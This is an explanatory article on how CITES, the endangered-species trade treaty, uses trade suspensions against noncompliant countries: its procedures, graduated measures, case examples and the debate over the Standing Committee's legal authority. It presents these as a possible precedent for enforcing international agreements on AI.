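# CITES trade suspensions as a precedent for enforcing AI agreements

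## What is CITES, and what is a trade suspension?

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973), or CITES, protects wild animals and plants by controlling their movement across borders. Since 1985, its governing bodies have responded to persistent noncompliance with trade suspensions. A suspension is a recommendation that all members stop trading the wildlife on the treaty's lists with one named country. Governments that agreed on limits for artificial intelligence would also need some response to a member that broke them. They could each react alone or, as CITES members do, agree in advance on a joint response.

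Delegations from 80 countries negotiated the treaty in Washington, and it entered into force on 1 July 1975. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025), it now has 185 parties (the states that have joined, plus the European Union) and covers more than 40,900 species. About 34,310 of those are plants, which also account for most of the value of legal trade in listed species. The Secretariat estimated that this trade was worth roughly $9.8 billion for plants and $1.8 billion for animals between 2016 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (2026).

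### Lists and permits

The treaty applies to trade between countries, while national law governs sales within a country. "Trade" includes exports, imports, re-exports and landings of specimens taken on the high seas. A "specimen" can be alive or dead. For most listed animals it can also be any recognisable part, so a tusk or a skin needs papers just as a live animal does.

How strictly CITES controls trade in a species depends on which of three lists the species is on. Appendix I covers species at risk of extinction that trade affects or may affect, including all eight species of pangolin. Commercial trade in these is generally illegal, though parties may allow some movement for purposes such as research or breeding. Appendix II covers species that could become at risk if trade went uncontrolled. It also covers species that officials have to regulate to control that trade, usually because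 they look similar. Roughly 97% of listed species are in Appendix II, and businesses may trade them as long as the trade does not harm the species' survival in the wild. Adding a species to Appendix I or II, or removing one, requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. Any party can add a species to Appendix III by itself when it wants other countries' help in enforcing its own restrictions, as Pakistan did for the common peafowl.

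A party that objects to a listing can enter a reservation, after which the other parties treat it as a non-member for trade in that species. Japan had 32 reservations in May 2025, all for marine species, according to the Congressional Research Service.

National officials run the permit system. Each party has a Management Authority, which grants permits, and a Scientific Authority, which advises it. Before an Appendix II specimen can leave a country, the Scientific Authority must advise that the export will not be detrimental to the survival of the species. The Management Authority must be satisfied that obtaining the specimen did not break the country's wildlife laws and, for a live animal, that the exporter will ship it with as little risk of injury or cruelty as possible. The importing country must see the export permit before it lets the specimen in. For an Appendix I specimen, it must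 also issue an import permit, after checking that the buyer does not want the specimen for primarily commercial purposes. The treaty exempts, among other things, many personal belongings and loans between registered scientific institutions.

An importing country therefore relies on the exporting country's permit as assurance that the catch was lawful and sustainable. Its own officials cannot count the wild population or inspect the place of capture.

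### What each party has to do

That trust is reasonable only if every party does its part. The duties that matter most for compliance are in Articles VIII and IX of the treaty. Article VIII requires each party to enforce the convention and prohibit trade that violates it. Each party's measures must include penalties for trading or possessing illegal specimens, and a way to confiscate them or send them back. Article IX requires each party to designate the two authorities.

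A party must also keep trade records that list the exporters and importers, the number and type of permits it granted, the countries it traded with, and the species and quantities involved. It sends the Secretariat a summary of these records every year and a report on its laws and enforcement every two years.

The Secretariat checks whether each party's national laws contain four required elements: designated authorities, a ban on trade that violates the treaty, penalties, and powers of confiscation. As of November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, 65 of the 185 parties had laws that lacked at least one of them.

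International statistics on wildlife trade are based on the parties' annual reports. A party that files no report for three years running, without adequate justification, can face a suspension of all its trade in listed species. After one Standing Committee meeting, the conservation group Save the Elephants reported that 14 parties had 60 days to submit their reports or risk suspension.

### Who decides

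All the parties make up the Conference of the Parties (CoP), which meets every two to three years. It amends Appendices I and II, sets the budget and adopts the resolutions that fill in the treaty's general terms. The most recent meeting, CoP20 in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, ended in December 2025 after 114 agenda items and 353 decisions, and the next will be in Panama in 2028. The CoP meets too rarely to follow one country's case from month to month.

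The Conference leaves that work to the Standing Committee. Under CITES's *Resolution Conf. 18.2*, the parties elect the committee's regional members from six regions: Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, Oceania, and Central and South America with the Caribbean. A region's seats depend on how many parties it contains, not on their trade volume or financial contributions. A region with up to 15 parties gets one seat, and the number rises in steps to four for a region with more than 45. Switzerland, which keeps the treaty's official documents as its depositary, and the hosts of the previous and next Conferences also sit on the committee, but without an ordinary vote. The committee normally holds two regular meetings between Conferences.

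Under CITES's *Rules of Procedure* (2022), the committee decides by consensus as far as possible. If that fails, the chair, or regional members from at least two regions, can propose a vote. The motion needs a simple majority of the regional members voting for or against it, and fails on a tie unless Switzerland breaks the tie. The quorum is seven regional members from at least four regions. With only seven present, four votes would be enough to recommend a suspension, and fewer if anyone abstained. Parties without a seat on the committee can attend and speak, including in closed sessions, so a country can defend itself when its case is on the agenda.

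The committee can also act between meetings, but an urgent decision can take up to 79 days even if nobody objects. The rules allow 40 days for comments, up to 14 for the chair to revise and submit the proposal, and 25 for objections. An objection leads to a vote by email.

The third body is the Secretariat, a permanent staff in Geneva provided by the UN Environment Programme. It gathers information about a possible breach, writes to the country concerned and proposes measures to the committee, but it has no vote. Its staff is small for a treaty of this size, and the Conference approved a budget of about $6.6 million for 2026.

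Cambodia's trade in long-tailed macaques, which laboratories use in biomedical research, shows how the Secretariat and the committee divide the work. In November 2025 the Secretariat gave Cambodia a series of recommendations on managing the capture, breeding and export of the monkeys. The worry was that farms might be laundering wild-caught monkeys by passing them off as captive-bred. *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the Secretariat found little progress and could neither confirm nor rule out fraud or corruption. The Secretariat published its assessment on 5 October 2026, four weeks before the committee's 81st meeting (SC81) in Geneva. The Geneva Environment Network's *81st Meeting of the CITES Standing Committee* lists trade in captive-bred specimens among the compliance matters on the agenda.

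### One shipment

The committee recommends a suspension only after trying milder steps, from advice to formal warnings. The legal basis for such a recommendation is open to dispute.

Suppose a dealer in the Solomon Islands wants to ship a crate of giant clams, an Appendix II species, to an aquarium supplier abroad. In March the dealer gets an export permit from the national Management Authority. The permit covers only that consignment and is valid for six months. Normally, the dealer ships the clams in May, the importing country's Management Authority checks, cancels and keeps the permit, and the supplier collects the crate.

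Now suppose that in April the Standing Committee recommends suspending trade in giant clams from the Solomon Islands, as it did in one of the cases Save the Elephants described. The dealer's permit does not expire for months, and nobody has alleged that it is forged. The importing country should still refuse the clams. According to CITES (2016), a Secretariat paper on the treaty's compliance procedures, once a suspension takes effect, parties should not accept the affected country's permits, even those issued before the decision, unless the committee has said otherwise.

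This is hard on a dealer who did everything correctly in March. But if earlier permits stayed valid for their full six months, a government that saw a suspension coming could issue many of them the week before and keep exporting until they expired. The rule also fits the reason for the suspension, at least where the committee doubts that the country's authorities are checking what they certify, since a permit from March then deserves no more confidence than one from May.

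Most suspensions begin once the committee endorses the written summary of its decisions, usually before the meeting closes. Suspensions for missing annual reports generally start 60 days after the meeting, to give the country a last chance to file.

### How much trade stops

The clam case is a species-specific suspension, which covers one species or group from one country. The Solomon Islands' other exports are unaffected. Save the Elephants listed several others from the same meeting, including suspensions for grey parrots from the Democratic Republic of Congo, seahorses from Guinea and Senegal, and corals from Fiji. Parrot exporters had flouted the agreed quotas, and the country lacked scientific data on how many of the birds remained in the wild.

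A country-wide suspension covers every listed species and stops either commercial trade only or all trade. When only commercial trade is suspended, a zoo or a research institute may still be able to exchange specimens under the usual permits. According to the Congressional Research Service, Afghanistan, Djibouti and Grenada were under suspensions of all trade in November 2025, and another nine countries, including Guinea, Lebanon, Libya and Oman, were under suspensions of commercial trade. Most suspensions in force at the time were species-specific.

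The severity of a suspension depends partly on what the country did wrong. A country that fails to file annual reports faces a suspension of all trade. In January 2016, after several parties failed to report progress on their plans against ivory trafficking, the committee recommended suspending their commercial trade in all listed species, not just elephants, until they submitted the reports. A country can be under more than one suspension at once for separate failings, and each lasts until the country meets the conditions for lifting it.

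The word "trade" keeps its full treaty meaning, so a country under a country-wide suspension should be unable to buy listed wildlife from other countries or sell it to them. Confiscated live animals that need a home abroad are a standing exception. The committee can also choose a milder measure, an export quota, which lets a country keep selling a limited number of specimens.

### Who carries it out

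A suspension is an instruction to countries other than the one at fault. The Secretariat sends all parties a Notification that gives the country's name, the legal grounds, and the measure's scope, start date and duration. The suspension usually lasts until the Secretariat or the committee is satisfied that the country has fixed the problem. A Notification can also name a country outside the treaty. The Secretariat writes separately to the named country to explain what it must do to have the measure lifted.

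Each country then carries out the suspension itself. Its Management Authority is responsible for telling the customs service, wildlife traders and the public. If the dealer's clams arrive at a port where the customs officer has not heard of the suspension, or where the government has decided to ignore it, CITES has no staff there to stop them.

Breaches of a suspension may also go unnoticed. According to the 2016 CITES paper, nobody at that time systematically monitored whether parties were carrying out suspensions. The Secretariat had no core budget for monitoring all the compliance procedures, and it had neither the capacity nor the mandate to check whether individual permits were valid. Later checks relied mainly on parties' annual reports, which some parties fail to send. If a party let in a shipment against a recommendation and then left it out of its report, the official figures could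 be misleading. The Secretariat suggested an automated search of the trade database for transactions that appeared to break a suspension, but this would find only reported trade.

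## How does a case move from a first letter to a suspension?

A case usually begins with a letter and can end in a suspension. When the Secretariat learns that a country may be breaking the rules, it writes to that country's Management Authority to ask for an explanation. Resolution Conf. 14.3, which the Conference of the Parties adopted in 2007, describes what can happen next.

John Scanlon, a former Secretary-General of CITES, points out that the treaty contains no compliance mechanism, only an article under which the Secretariat can raise problems and the Conference can make recommendations. The 2007 resolution largely codified what the parties were already doing, but they took five years to agree on it. The Conference asked for guidelines in 2002, and the first draft met objections. According to CITES's record, Australia found it overly complex and judicial, and Mexico wanted new guidelines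 that gave more weight to helping countries comply. The final version is a non-binding guide of 37 short paragraphs that describes its approach as "supportive and non-adversarial".

The version of the CITES compliance guide now in force dates from CoP20, according to ECOLEX's *Procédures CITES pour le respect de la Convention* (2007). The 2019 revision laid out the whole path from first letter to suspension, and later proposals mainly added to it. CITES's *Compliance Assistance Programme* (2022) proposed two new paragraphs on a scheme of targeted help for countries with persistent problems, but did not change the guide's steps. For CoP20, the Secretariat drafted a template for the action plans that countries submit. *Summary of the 20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties* (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025) reported that China, Canada and India wanted the text to make clear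 that the template was voluntary. The United States asked for wording on the non-binding nature of the Standing Committee's recommendations. The Conference adopted the package with amendments. It also told the committee to consider how to handle compliance matters better and to report to the next Conference, according to InforMEA.

### From the letter to the committee

The Secretariat gets most of its information from the parties themselves, through their annual and biennial reports, the texts of their laws, and their answers to its questions. Other countries can also raise a concern about a party, either with that party directly or through the Secretariat.

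In February 2024, for example, officials in Togo asked Guyana to confirm two export permits for 12 golden lion tamarins and 20 macaws, all Appendix I animals. Guyana replied that it had issued neither permit and that both species live only in Brazil. Togo seized the animals, and Brazil took them back. Guyana's officials then searched the CITES trade database and found other exports, mainly of live mammals and birds, that importing countries had attributed to Guyana but Guyana had never authorised. They wrote to five of those countries for details. None had answered by the time the Secretariat described the case in CITES's *Implementation of Article XIII and Resolution Conf. 14.3 (Rev. CoP19)* (2025).

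Guyana may have been the victim of forgers, although the trade records alone made it look like the offender. This is a good reason for the procedure to begin by asking the party for the facts. Under the guide, as published after the 2019 Conference, the Secretariat passes on what it has heard, and the party replies with any relevant facts "in so far as its laws permit". Where appropriate, the party also proposes a remedy. Their letters are generally confidential, but findings and reports generally are not. CITES has no power to send inspectors into a country without its consent, but if the party thinks an inquiry is desirable, people it has authorised may carry one out.

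The party then gets "every opportunity" to correct the fault within reasonable time limits, though the guide does not specify how long that is. The guide also encourages countries to report their own problems early, such as a deadline they expect to miss, and to ask for help.

Some countries do not reply. In May 2024 Maldives complained that seven parties, including Indonesia, Kenya and Sri Lanka, appeared to be exporting oceanic whitetip sharks without properly checking that the catch was legal. The Secretariat forwarded the letter in July. According to CITES, the Secretariat had heard nothing from any of the seven when it wrote its report for the committee's February 2025 meeting.

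If the country does not do enough, the Secretariat takes the case to the Standing Committee. It generally does so in writing, naming the obligations at issue and assessing why the country may be unable to meet them. If a case reaches the committee by another route, the committee normally either rejects it as trivial or ill-founded or sends it back to the Secretariat so that the country can still respond. The committee takes up such a case directly only in exceptional circumstances and after consulting the country.

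A country that cannot afford to attend the committee's discussion of its case can ask the Secretariat or the committee to help it find the money.

Not every case that gets this far leads to a penalty. By 2022 the Secretariat had received allegations that Viet Nam was trading in illegal timber. Cambodia had supplied evidence that Vietnamese officials repeatedly accepted fake permits for Siamese rosewood between 2013 and 2015. The Secretariat was seeking an invitation to investigate in the country, according to CITES's *Implementation of Article XIII and Resolution Conf. 14.3 (Rev. CoP18)* (2022). Almost three years after taking up the matter, the committee agreed that there was no current evidence of a compliance problem to pursue, according to CITES's *Summary* (2025). It still recommended that Viet Nam train its officials to identify timber species and make an inventory of its stockpiles.

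### What the committee can do short of suspension

Paragraph 29 of the guide gives the committee eight measures for a problem that the country has not resolved. It can:

- give advice and help the country find assistance;
- ask for special reports;
- send a written caution that asks for a response and offers help;
- recommend specific training or other capacity-building;
- provide assistance inside the country, with a technical assessment and a verification visit, if the country invites it;
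- notify all parties publicly that the country has known about the problem and has not responded satisfactorily;
- warn the country that it is in noncompliance;
- request a compliance action plan.

The action plan is the most demanding of these. It must set out the steps the country will take, a timetable, and how to tell whether each step is complete. The Secretariat's draft template also has columns for the agency in charge, the cost and the source of funds. In its guidance, the Secretariat reminds countries that the committee's recommendations are addressed to the whole government. A Management Authority can change how it issues permits, but it may need the justice ministry, customs or other agencies to do the rest. In February 2025 the committee gave Laos 60 days to prepare such a plan, covering matters from tiger farms to elephant registration.

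The committee may choose one measure or several at once, and paragraph 29 does not require it to start with the mildest. Under paragraph 32, it should consider the country's capacity, especially if the country is developing, and above all if it is among the least developed or is a small island state. It should also consider the cause, type, degree and frequency of the problem. The measure should be proportionate to the gravity of the fault, and the committee should consider how it might affect conservation and sustainable use. A country's capacity can also collapse suddenly. Harris and colleagues reported that at CoP20 the Conference asked the Secretariat to publish draft guidance for countries where exceptional circumstances prevent CITES from functioning properly.

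The guide provides for the committee to explain how it weighed these factors. In its 2016 paper, CITES acknowledged that the recommendations did not always state the cause of the problem, because the summaries of the committee's decisions are so brief. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell why one country got a caution and another a suspension.

The same paper proposed to put the measures in order of severity. The order in paragraph 29 is not quite that: public notification comes before the warning to the country, for instance, although a public notice is presumably the harsher of the two. The Secretariat called its version the "onion model", with graduated layers of measures:

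1. A written caution.
2. A warning letter.
3. A public notification.
4. A compliance action plan.
5. A recommendation to suspend trade, or a related measure such as an export quota or a requirement to confirm the country's export permits.

Requests for special reports or training come early, before the caution. Assistance and monitoring can accompany the other measures. The model organised the options without requiring every country to pass through each layer, and the Secretariat noted that the committee could still take several measures together.

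The Secretariat had found that the committee made only limited use of the measures it already had. Outside the reviews of national laws and of exports of Appendix II species, compliance measures had "often consisted of recommendations to suspend trade". The guide treats suspension as a last resort, but in many of those cases the committee had apparently skipped the cautions, warnings and public notices that should come first. The paper describes practice up to 2016 only in general terms and doesn't count how often this happened.

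### When trade stops, and when it starts again

Under paragraph 30, the committee may recommend a suspension if a party's problem is "unresolved and persistent" and the party is "showing no intention to achieve compliance". It may also recommend one for a country outside the treaty that does not issue the equivalent documents CITES requires for trade with non-members. Every recommendation must rest explicitly on the treaty and any resolutions that apply.

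The committee can establish persistence fairly easily from the file, but intention is harder to judge because a government can submit plans and draft laws for years without putting any of them into effect. One test is to set a deadline and say what may happen if the country misses it. If the country ignores even that, the committee has close to direct evidence of its intentions. In March 2022 the committee asked Laos to report by 28 February 2023 on what it had done during 2022, and warned that insufficient progress could lead to a suspension of all commercial trade. Nigeria got a similar warning at the same meeting, with a deadline of 14 September 2022. According to CITES, the Secretariat was worried by the timing and substance of Nigeria's reports and by its lack of response to offers of help.

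The rule for ending a suspension, in paragraph 34, is more lenient toward the country than the rule for starting one. The committee withdraws its recommendation as soon as the country has resolved the problem or made "sufficient progress". It generally reviews every suspension at each meeting, and the Secretariat monitors them between meetings and promptly tells all parties when one ends.

How easily a country can get a suspension lifted therefore depends on the conditions the committee sets. Two decisions from February 2025, both in the CITES summary of the meeting, show how much these conditions can differ. Nigeria was under a suspension of commercial trade in West African rosewood, a timber tree. To have it lifted, Nigeria had to produce a scientific finding, acceptable to the Secretariat and the chair of the Plants Committee, that exports would not harm the species. It also had to show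 that it was properly checking whether the wood was legally obtained.

Guinea, which was under a suspension of all commercial trade, had ten conditions to meet. Some were concrete, such as proving that it had moved 40% of the proceeds from a rosewood stockpile, at least $144,716, into an account for conservation and CITES work. Others had no obvious end point, such as continuing to investigate trafficking syndicates and considering a strategy against corruption. Guinea could work on these for years without being able to show that it had finished, so its release depends more on the committee's judgment than Nigeria's does.

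### Six tracks to a suspension

The guide is a general framework. Several of the procedures it covers are older than the guide, and each has its own conditions for starting and ending. The table lists the main ones and the resolution each depends on.

| Track | What starts it | Time limit | What a suspension covers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laws (Conf. 8.4) | The Secretariat finds that a country's law meets the minimum requirements only in part, or generally fails to meet them | The Conference decides the procedure for reviewing progress | Usually commercial trade in all listed species | The country adopts an adequate law or makes sufficient progress |
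| Annual reports (Conf. 11.17) | The country sends no report for three consecutive years, without adequate justification | Usually 60 days after the committee's meeting | All trade in all listed species | The country supplies the missing reports |
| Article XIII (Conf. 11.3) | The Secretariat is satisfied that trade is harming a listed species, or that a country is not implementing the treaty effectively | One month to reply, or to acknowledge the letter and give an expected date | Anything from one species to all listed species | The country meets the committee's conditions or makes sufficient progress |
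| Review of Significant Trade (Conf. 12.8) | Scientific committees doubt that exports of an Appendix II species are sustainable | Deadlines for carrying out the recommendations | One species or group from one country | The committee is satisfied, often with an export quota in place |
| National Ivory Action Plans (Conf. 10.10) | The committee identifies a country as important in the illegal ivory trade | Dates in the country's own plan | In January 2016, commercial trade in all listed species | In January 2016, a progress report showing some progress |
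| Captive-bred animals (Conf. 17.7) | A review raises doubts about animals that a country reports as bred in captivity | A reasonable time, under the general guide | Usually the species under review | The country resolves the problem or makes sufficient progress |

**National laws.** Under the National Legislation Project, which dates from 1992, the Secretariat analyses each party's law and, with the party's agreement, places it in Category 1, 2 or 3. Category 1 is for laws that fully meet the minimum requirements. Countries in the other two categories may receive a caution, a public notice or a request for a legislative plan before the committee turns to suspension. The Conference has sometimes decided in advance that the committee should recommend a suspension if countries in certain categories failed to act. With its decisions, the committee has generally told these countries where they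 can get help, and it has asked parties with adequate laws to assist them.

**Article XIII** is the track for problems that affect a country's whole system. The Secretariat often visits, if the government invites it, and makes recommendations on matters ranging from permits to policing. In 2016 CITES recommended using this track more often for countries facing several procedures at once, sometimes along with suspicions about their own officials. The committee has since adapted it for a single species. In March 2022 the committee ordered an expedited Article XIII process for West African rosewood, covering every country where the tree grows.

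In the **Review of Significant Trade**, the two scientific committees of CITES, the Animals and Plants Committees, select combinations of a species and an exporting country, largely from trade data. The Secretariat asks those countries for information, and a UN Environment Programme centre compiles a report on the species' biology, management and trade. The scientific committee drops the case if the evidence satisfies it. Otherwise, it keeps the country in the review and makes recommendations.

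CITES's *Overview* (2025) reports that Jordan left this process early by explaining that it did not export its own saker falcons and only re-exported birds it had imported legally. In July 2024 the Animals Committee reviewed exports of scalloped hammerhead sharks from eight countries. It released China, Indonesia and Oman, and kept Kenya, Mexico, Nicaragua, Sri Lanka and Yemen under review. In August the Secretariat sent the recommendations to the remaining countries. If a country does not carry them out, the Secretariat consults the scientific committee's chair and then proposes action to the Standing Committee, with a suspension as the last resort.

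Many cases end in an export quota. In November 2023 the Standing Committee released Indonesia from the review of one freshwater turtle, provided that it exported no more than 125 live animals, with shells no longer than 10 centimetres. Cameroon left the review of a chameleon by publishing an export quota of zero. This blocks exports as a suspension would, but Cameroon set the limit itself, and it does not depend on a recommendation to other countries.

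At each meeting, the Standing Committee should re-examine any suspension under this review that is more than two years old. Suspensions do not lapse after two years, and normally only a specific decision at a regular meeting can end one. Several suspensions of trade in Malagasy reptiles, in force since January 1995, were still listed in November 2024.

A National Ivory Action Plan commits a country to urgent changes in its laws, enforcement and public information, with dates and milestones. The committee first requested these plans in March 2013. By 2016 it had identified the 22 parties of greatest concern over illegal ivory: eight of "primary concern", eight of "secondary concern" and six of "importance to watch". It had asked 19 of them for plans.

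A ban on ivory alone would probably have put little pressure on the governments that faced suspensions in January 2016, because most international commercial trade in ivory was already illegal. The committee chose a broader measure, which affected exporters and importers who had nothing to do with elephants.

**Captive-bred animals.** The newest track deals with the kind of laundering suspected in Cambodia's macaque trade. In January 2016 the Standing Committee backed a proposed resolution on captive-bred and ranched animals that would follow the general compliance guide. The Conference revised the resulting procedure at CoP20 and asked the Secretariat to build a database to track cases, if funding allowed.

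The macaque case shows that one problem can go through more than one process at once. The Animals Committee was already reviewing the trade when, in February 2025, the Secretariat suggested working more closely with Cambodia and seeking an invitation to inspect its controls. It also urged importing countries to check shipments of the monkeys carefully. Nine months later, Cambodia received the recommendations described earlier.

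### A country that stops reporting

The track for annual reports is the most mechanical of the six, and its timing is the easiest to follow. Suppose a government stops sending reports after a reorganisation leaves nobody in charge of them. Each report is due on 31 October of the year after the one it covers. The committee meeting in this example really took place, in February 2025, but the country and its later actions are invented.

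| Date | What happens | Months since the first missed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | The country misses the deadline for its report on 2021 | 0 |
| 31 October 2023 | It misses the deadline for 2022 | 12 |
| 31 October 2024 | It misses the deadline for 2023 | 24 |
| 8 February 2025 | The Standing Committee ends its meeting, having recommended a suspension from all trade in 60 days | 27 |
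| 9 April 2025 | The country has still sent nothing, and the suspension begins | 29 |
| 9 July 2025 | The country sends all three reports | 32 |
| 31 July 2025 | The Secretariat, satisfied with the reports, tells all parties that the suspension is over | 33 |

The country can avoid suspension at several points before April. It can send a report or give the committee an adequate reason for not sending one. The Secretariat may write to it, and the committee can issue a warning, since paragraph 29 gives national reporting as an example of when to use one. If the reports arrive during the 60 days, the suspension need not start.

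Even so, the process is slow. By 9 April 2025, more than four years had passed since the first shipments the country failed to report. During that time, other countries could see its trade only through their own records.

The three-year rule also leaves a gap. A country that sent one report every third year would never miss three in a row, so it would never trigger this seemingly automatic suspension. It would still be breaking Article VIII, and the committee could caution or warn it or open a case under Article XIII. Biennial reports on laws and enforcement had no compliance process of their own, according to the 2016 paper from CITES.

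Under the reporting resolution, the committee can act once a country has failed to report for three years without an adequate excuse. It does not have to judge the government's motives in the way paragraph 30 suggests. This makes the rule easy to apply evenly, and the country can easily fix the problem because it knows exactly which documents to send.

The drawback is that a country can face a very broad suspension for what may be a clerical failure. In March 2018, Dominica was under a suspension for missing annual reports when Germany imported 12 wild-caught parrots from the island for scientific purposes and captive breeding. Hurricane Maria had destroyed much of the birds' habitat, and Dominica's agriculture ministry had asked Germany for urgent help. The suspension covered all trade, though one limited to commercial trade could have allowed the transfer.

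Germany concluded that the suspension was not meant to prevent an emergency rescue, so it let the parrots in and informed the Secretariat afterwards. The Secretariat was still concerned years later, in part because the ministry that signed the export permit was not Dominica's designated Management Authority. According to CITES, the Secretariat raised the matter with Dominica during a visit in March 2024 and sent a formal letter that September. It was still waiting for an answer when it reported to the committee's meeting in February 2025.

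## What authority does the Standing Committee have to recommend a suspension?

No article of the treaty obliged Germany to observe the suspension on Dominica. The treaty does not mention sanctions. Under Article XIII, the Conference of the Parties can respond to a country's failings with "whatever recommendations it deems appropriate", but Scanlon notes that the treaty sets no consequence for ignoring one. The treaty does not mention the Standing Committee either. *Conservation Efforts Undermine the Legality Principle* (2008), by Christine Fuchs, a legal scholar then at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law, traces the committee to a 1979 resolution that turned an advisory steering committee into a permanent executive one.

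The Standing Committee gets its authority from the Conference of the Parties. Under the compliance guide, the Conference may delegate "certain authority" to the committee and may review its decisions. The Conference cannot order anyone to stop trading, so it cannot give the committee the power to do so.

The Standing Committee needs little authority to make a recommendation. The harder question is whether a country may act on it. A country that refuses a shipment with a genuine, unexpired export permit may be wronging the exporting country, and the committee's recommendation is a poor defence unless the importing country was free to refuse the shipment without it.

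### How the practice grew

The practice dates from the fifth Conference of the Parties (CoP5) in 1985. Peter Sand, a lawyer who was Secretary-General of CITES from 1978 to 1981, reviewed its history in *Enforcing CITES* (2013). He writes that the treaty's original text did not provide for trade embargoes and that the parties developed them gradually through resolutions.

At first the Conference itself recommended suspensions. The Standing Committee began to do so later, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures*, a study for the OECD (Andrew 1997). In 1992 the Conference set up a procedure for wild-caught animals under which the Secretariat could ask the committee to recommend strict measures, including suspensions, against a country that had not followed scientific advice. At the same Conference, the Secretariat suggested that late annual reports could be a reason for sanctions.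 The parties did not adopt this in a resolution then, but missing reports later became one of the standard grounds for suspension.

The Standing Committee was recommending trade suspensions before the Conference's resolutions explicitly provided for them. Fuchs found that the 2007 version of the resolution on compliance and enforcement, Conf. 11.3, still did not explicitly provide for trade sanctions.

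The compliance guide of the same year did mention trade suspensions, but the Conference only "takes note" of the guide and recommends that parties refer to it. The guide mostly codified existing practice, so it is good evidence of what the committee does, but it is not binding and so cannot be the legal basis for that practice.

The list of grounds for recommending a suspension has also grown. A footnote to paragraph 30 of the guide, which covers suspensions, lists the texts the committee can rely on. It had five entries in 2007 and seven by 2019, after the parties added the procedures for ivory action plans and captive-bred animals. Scanlon sees this footnote as the place where the compliance process could drift away from the treaty.

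### The case for legality

Article XIV is the best available basis for the committee's authority to recommend a suspension. It preserves each party's right to adopt "stricter domestic measures regarding the conditions for trade" in listed species, up to a complete ban. Some parties have used this right without prompting from the committee. Costa Rica and Paraguay, for example, passed laws against all international trade in certain species, according to IUCN's *Trade Measures in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2000), a study for the UN Environment Programme. If one party can lawfully close its border to listed wildlife from the Solomon Islands, the other parties can do the same on the same day. On this reading, when the committee recommends a suspension, it is asking all parties to use a right they already have. IUCN treats Article XIV as the legal basis for collective sanctions, and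 Fuchs, following Sand, describes the committee's recommendations in the same terms.

Sand calls the system "collective retorsion". In international law, retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as ending voluntary aid. It differs from a countermeasure, which is lawful only if the other state has already broken its obligations. A country engaged in retorsion therefore does not have to be able to show an earlier breach, as it would for a countermeasure.

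The term fits CITES well. The treaty obliges parties to stop certain shipments but does not oblige them to accept any. A country that refuses clams from the Solomon Islands therefore violates no right that the Solomon Islands has under CITES. The argument fails if another treaty gives exporters such a right, as the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may.

Four decades of practice also give the committee some authority to recommend suspensions, though probably not as a matter of binding custom. Scanlon suggests that consistent practice, together with a belief that the law requires it, could eventually create customary international law. But he calls the practice inconsistent, and there is little sign of the belief. The parties labelled their own guide non-binding, and at CoP20 the United States was still asking for wording to say that the committee's recommendations are non-binding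 too. Even so, a government that has sat through dozens of suspensions without objecting will probably struggle to argue that the committee has no authority to recommend one.

Unlike CITES, the Paris Agreement on climate change establishes its compliance committee in the treaty itself, in Article 15, so nobody needs to infer the committee's existence from a general power to make recommendations. But that committee has weaker powers than the Standing Committee. Christina Voigt, who co-chaired it, and Scanlon wrote in 2023 that its last resort against a party is to publish findings of fact about that party.

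### Three kinds of doubt

Voigt and Scanlon also report that Switzerland often questioned the legal basis for suspensions. Switzerland is the treaty's depositary, so its doubts would carry some weight, but the evidence for them is weak. It comes from unnamed former members of the Secretariat, and the article does not say why Switzerland had doubts or when it raised them.

Fuchs raises a slightly different objection, based on the principle of legality. As most civil-law democracies understand this principle, parliament has to enact a criminal offence, the text must be as clear and specific as possible, and courts may not apply it retroactively or stretch it by analogy. CITES obliges its parties to penalise illegal trade. Austria, Germany, Hungary and the Netherlands did this with criminal laws that refer to the species lists in an EU regulation, which automatically includes every species on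 the CITES lists. When the Conference adds a species, it therefore changes what counts as a crime in these countries without a vote in their parliaments. A trader also has to consult the current CITES lists to find out what the offence is.

Fuchs accepts that international law is looser on this point, since it allows even unwritten custom to define a crime. She wants clearer references to the lists and more involvement from legislatures, but she does not ask CITES to give up its power to amend the lists.

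She does not apply this argument to suspensions, and it does not apply to most of what happens under one, because a customs officer who refuses a crate or sends it back is not convicting anybody. The difficulty would arise if a country prosecuted the importer, because the offence would depend on a decision that a committee might have taken only days earlier, and the export permit might have been valid when the Management Authority issued it. A party can enter a reservation against a new listing, but it has no equivalent right against a suspension. Countries could largely avoid the problem by refusing or confiscating the goods and reserving criminal penalties for people who knew about the measure. Denmark made a comparable distinction for tourists who brought back souvenirs in good faith. Fuchs reports that officials usually confiscated Appendix II items and imposed fines for Appendix I items.

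Scanlon does not dispute that the committee may recommend suspensions, but in January 2024 he argued that it increasingly ignores the guide's steps in order to reach sanctions sooner. At the committee's 77th meeting (SC77) in November 2023, members and observers questioned why the Secretariat had raised certain cases, whether its "findings of fact" were accurate, and whether the proposed measures were proportionate. Scanlon warns that parties who find the process unfair may stop inviting the Secretariat to visit.

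He may be wrong that this is a recent decline, since the Secretariat made much the same observation in 2016, when he led it. The guide lets the committee skip milder measures, but doing so makes a suspension harder to justify legally, because the committee can hardly show that a government it has never warned has no intention of complying.

Part of the problem is lack of time. IISD's *Summary report, 6–10 November 2023* (2023) lists 77 agenda items and 2,701 pages of documents for SC77. Eleven of the items were Article XIII cases, and the committee dropped its discussion of about 20 others. Scanlon proposes a separate compliance committee or a subcommittee of the Standing Committee. The Standing Committee rejected a similar proposal in 2001, when the Secretariat suggested an implementation committee.

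### Treaty text or resolutions?

At SC77, parties also disagreed about what a country has to violate before the committee can act against it. Canada and China argued that the committee should judge compliance only against the articles of the treaty. Many other parties replied that the treaty cannot work unless countries also carry out the resolutions and decisions. This account comes from the IISD report, as quoted by Scanlon, who thinks Canada and China are legally right. China had an interest in the answer because the committee was examining its imports of Asian elephants at the same meeting.

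The disagreement makes no difference for some suspensions. Article VIII of the treaty requires annual reports, so a country that sends none is in breach on either view. But no article requires a country to write an ivory action plan or report on its progress. When the committee suspended trade with several countries in January 2016 for failing to report on their plans, it was enforcing a duty that came from resolutions and its own requests. On the Canadian and Chinese view, it would have had to show something more, such as a failure to enforce the ban on illegal trade under Article VIII.

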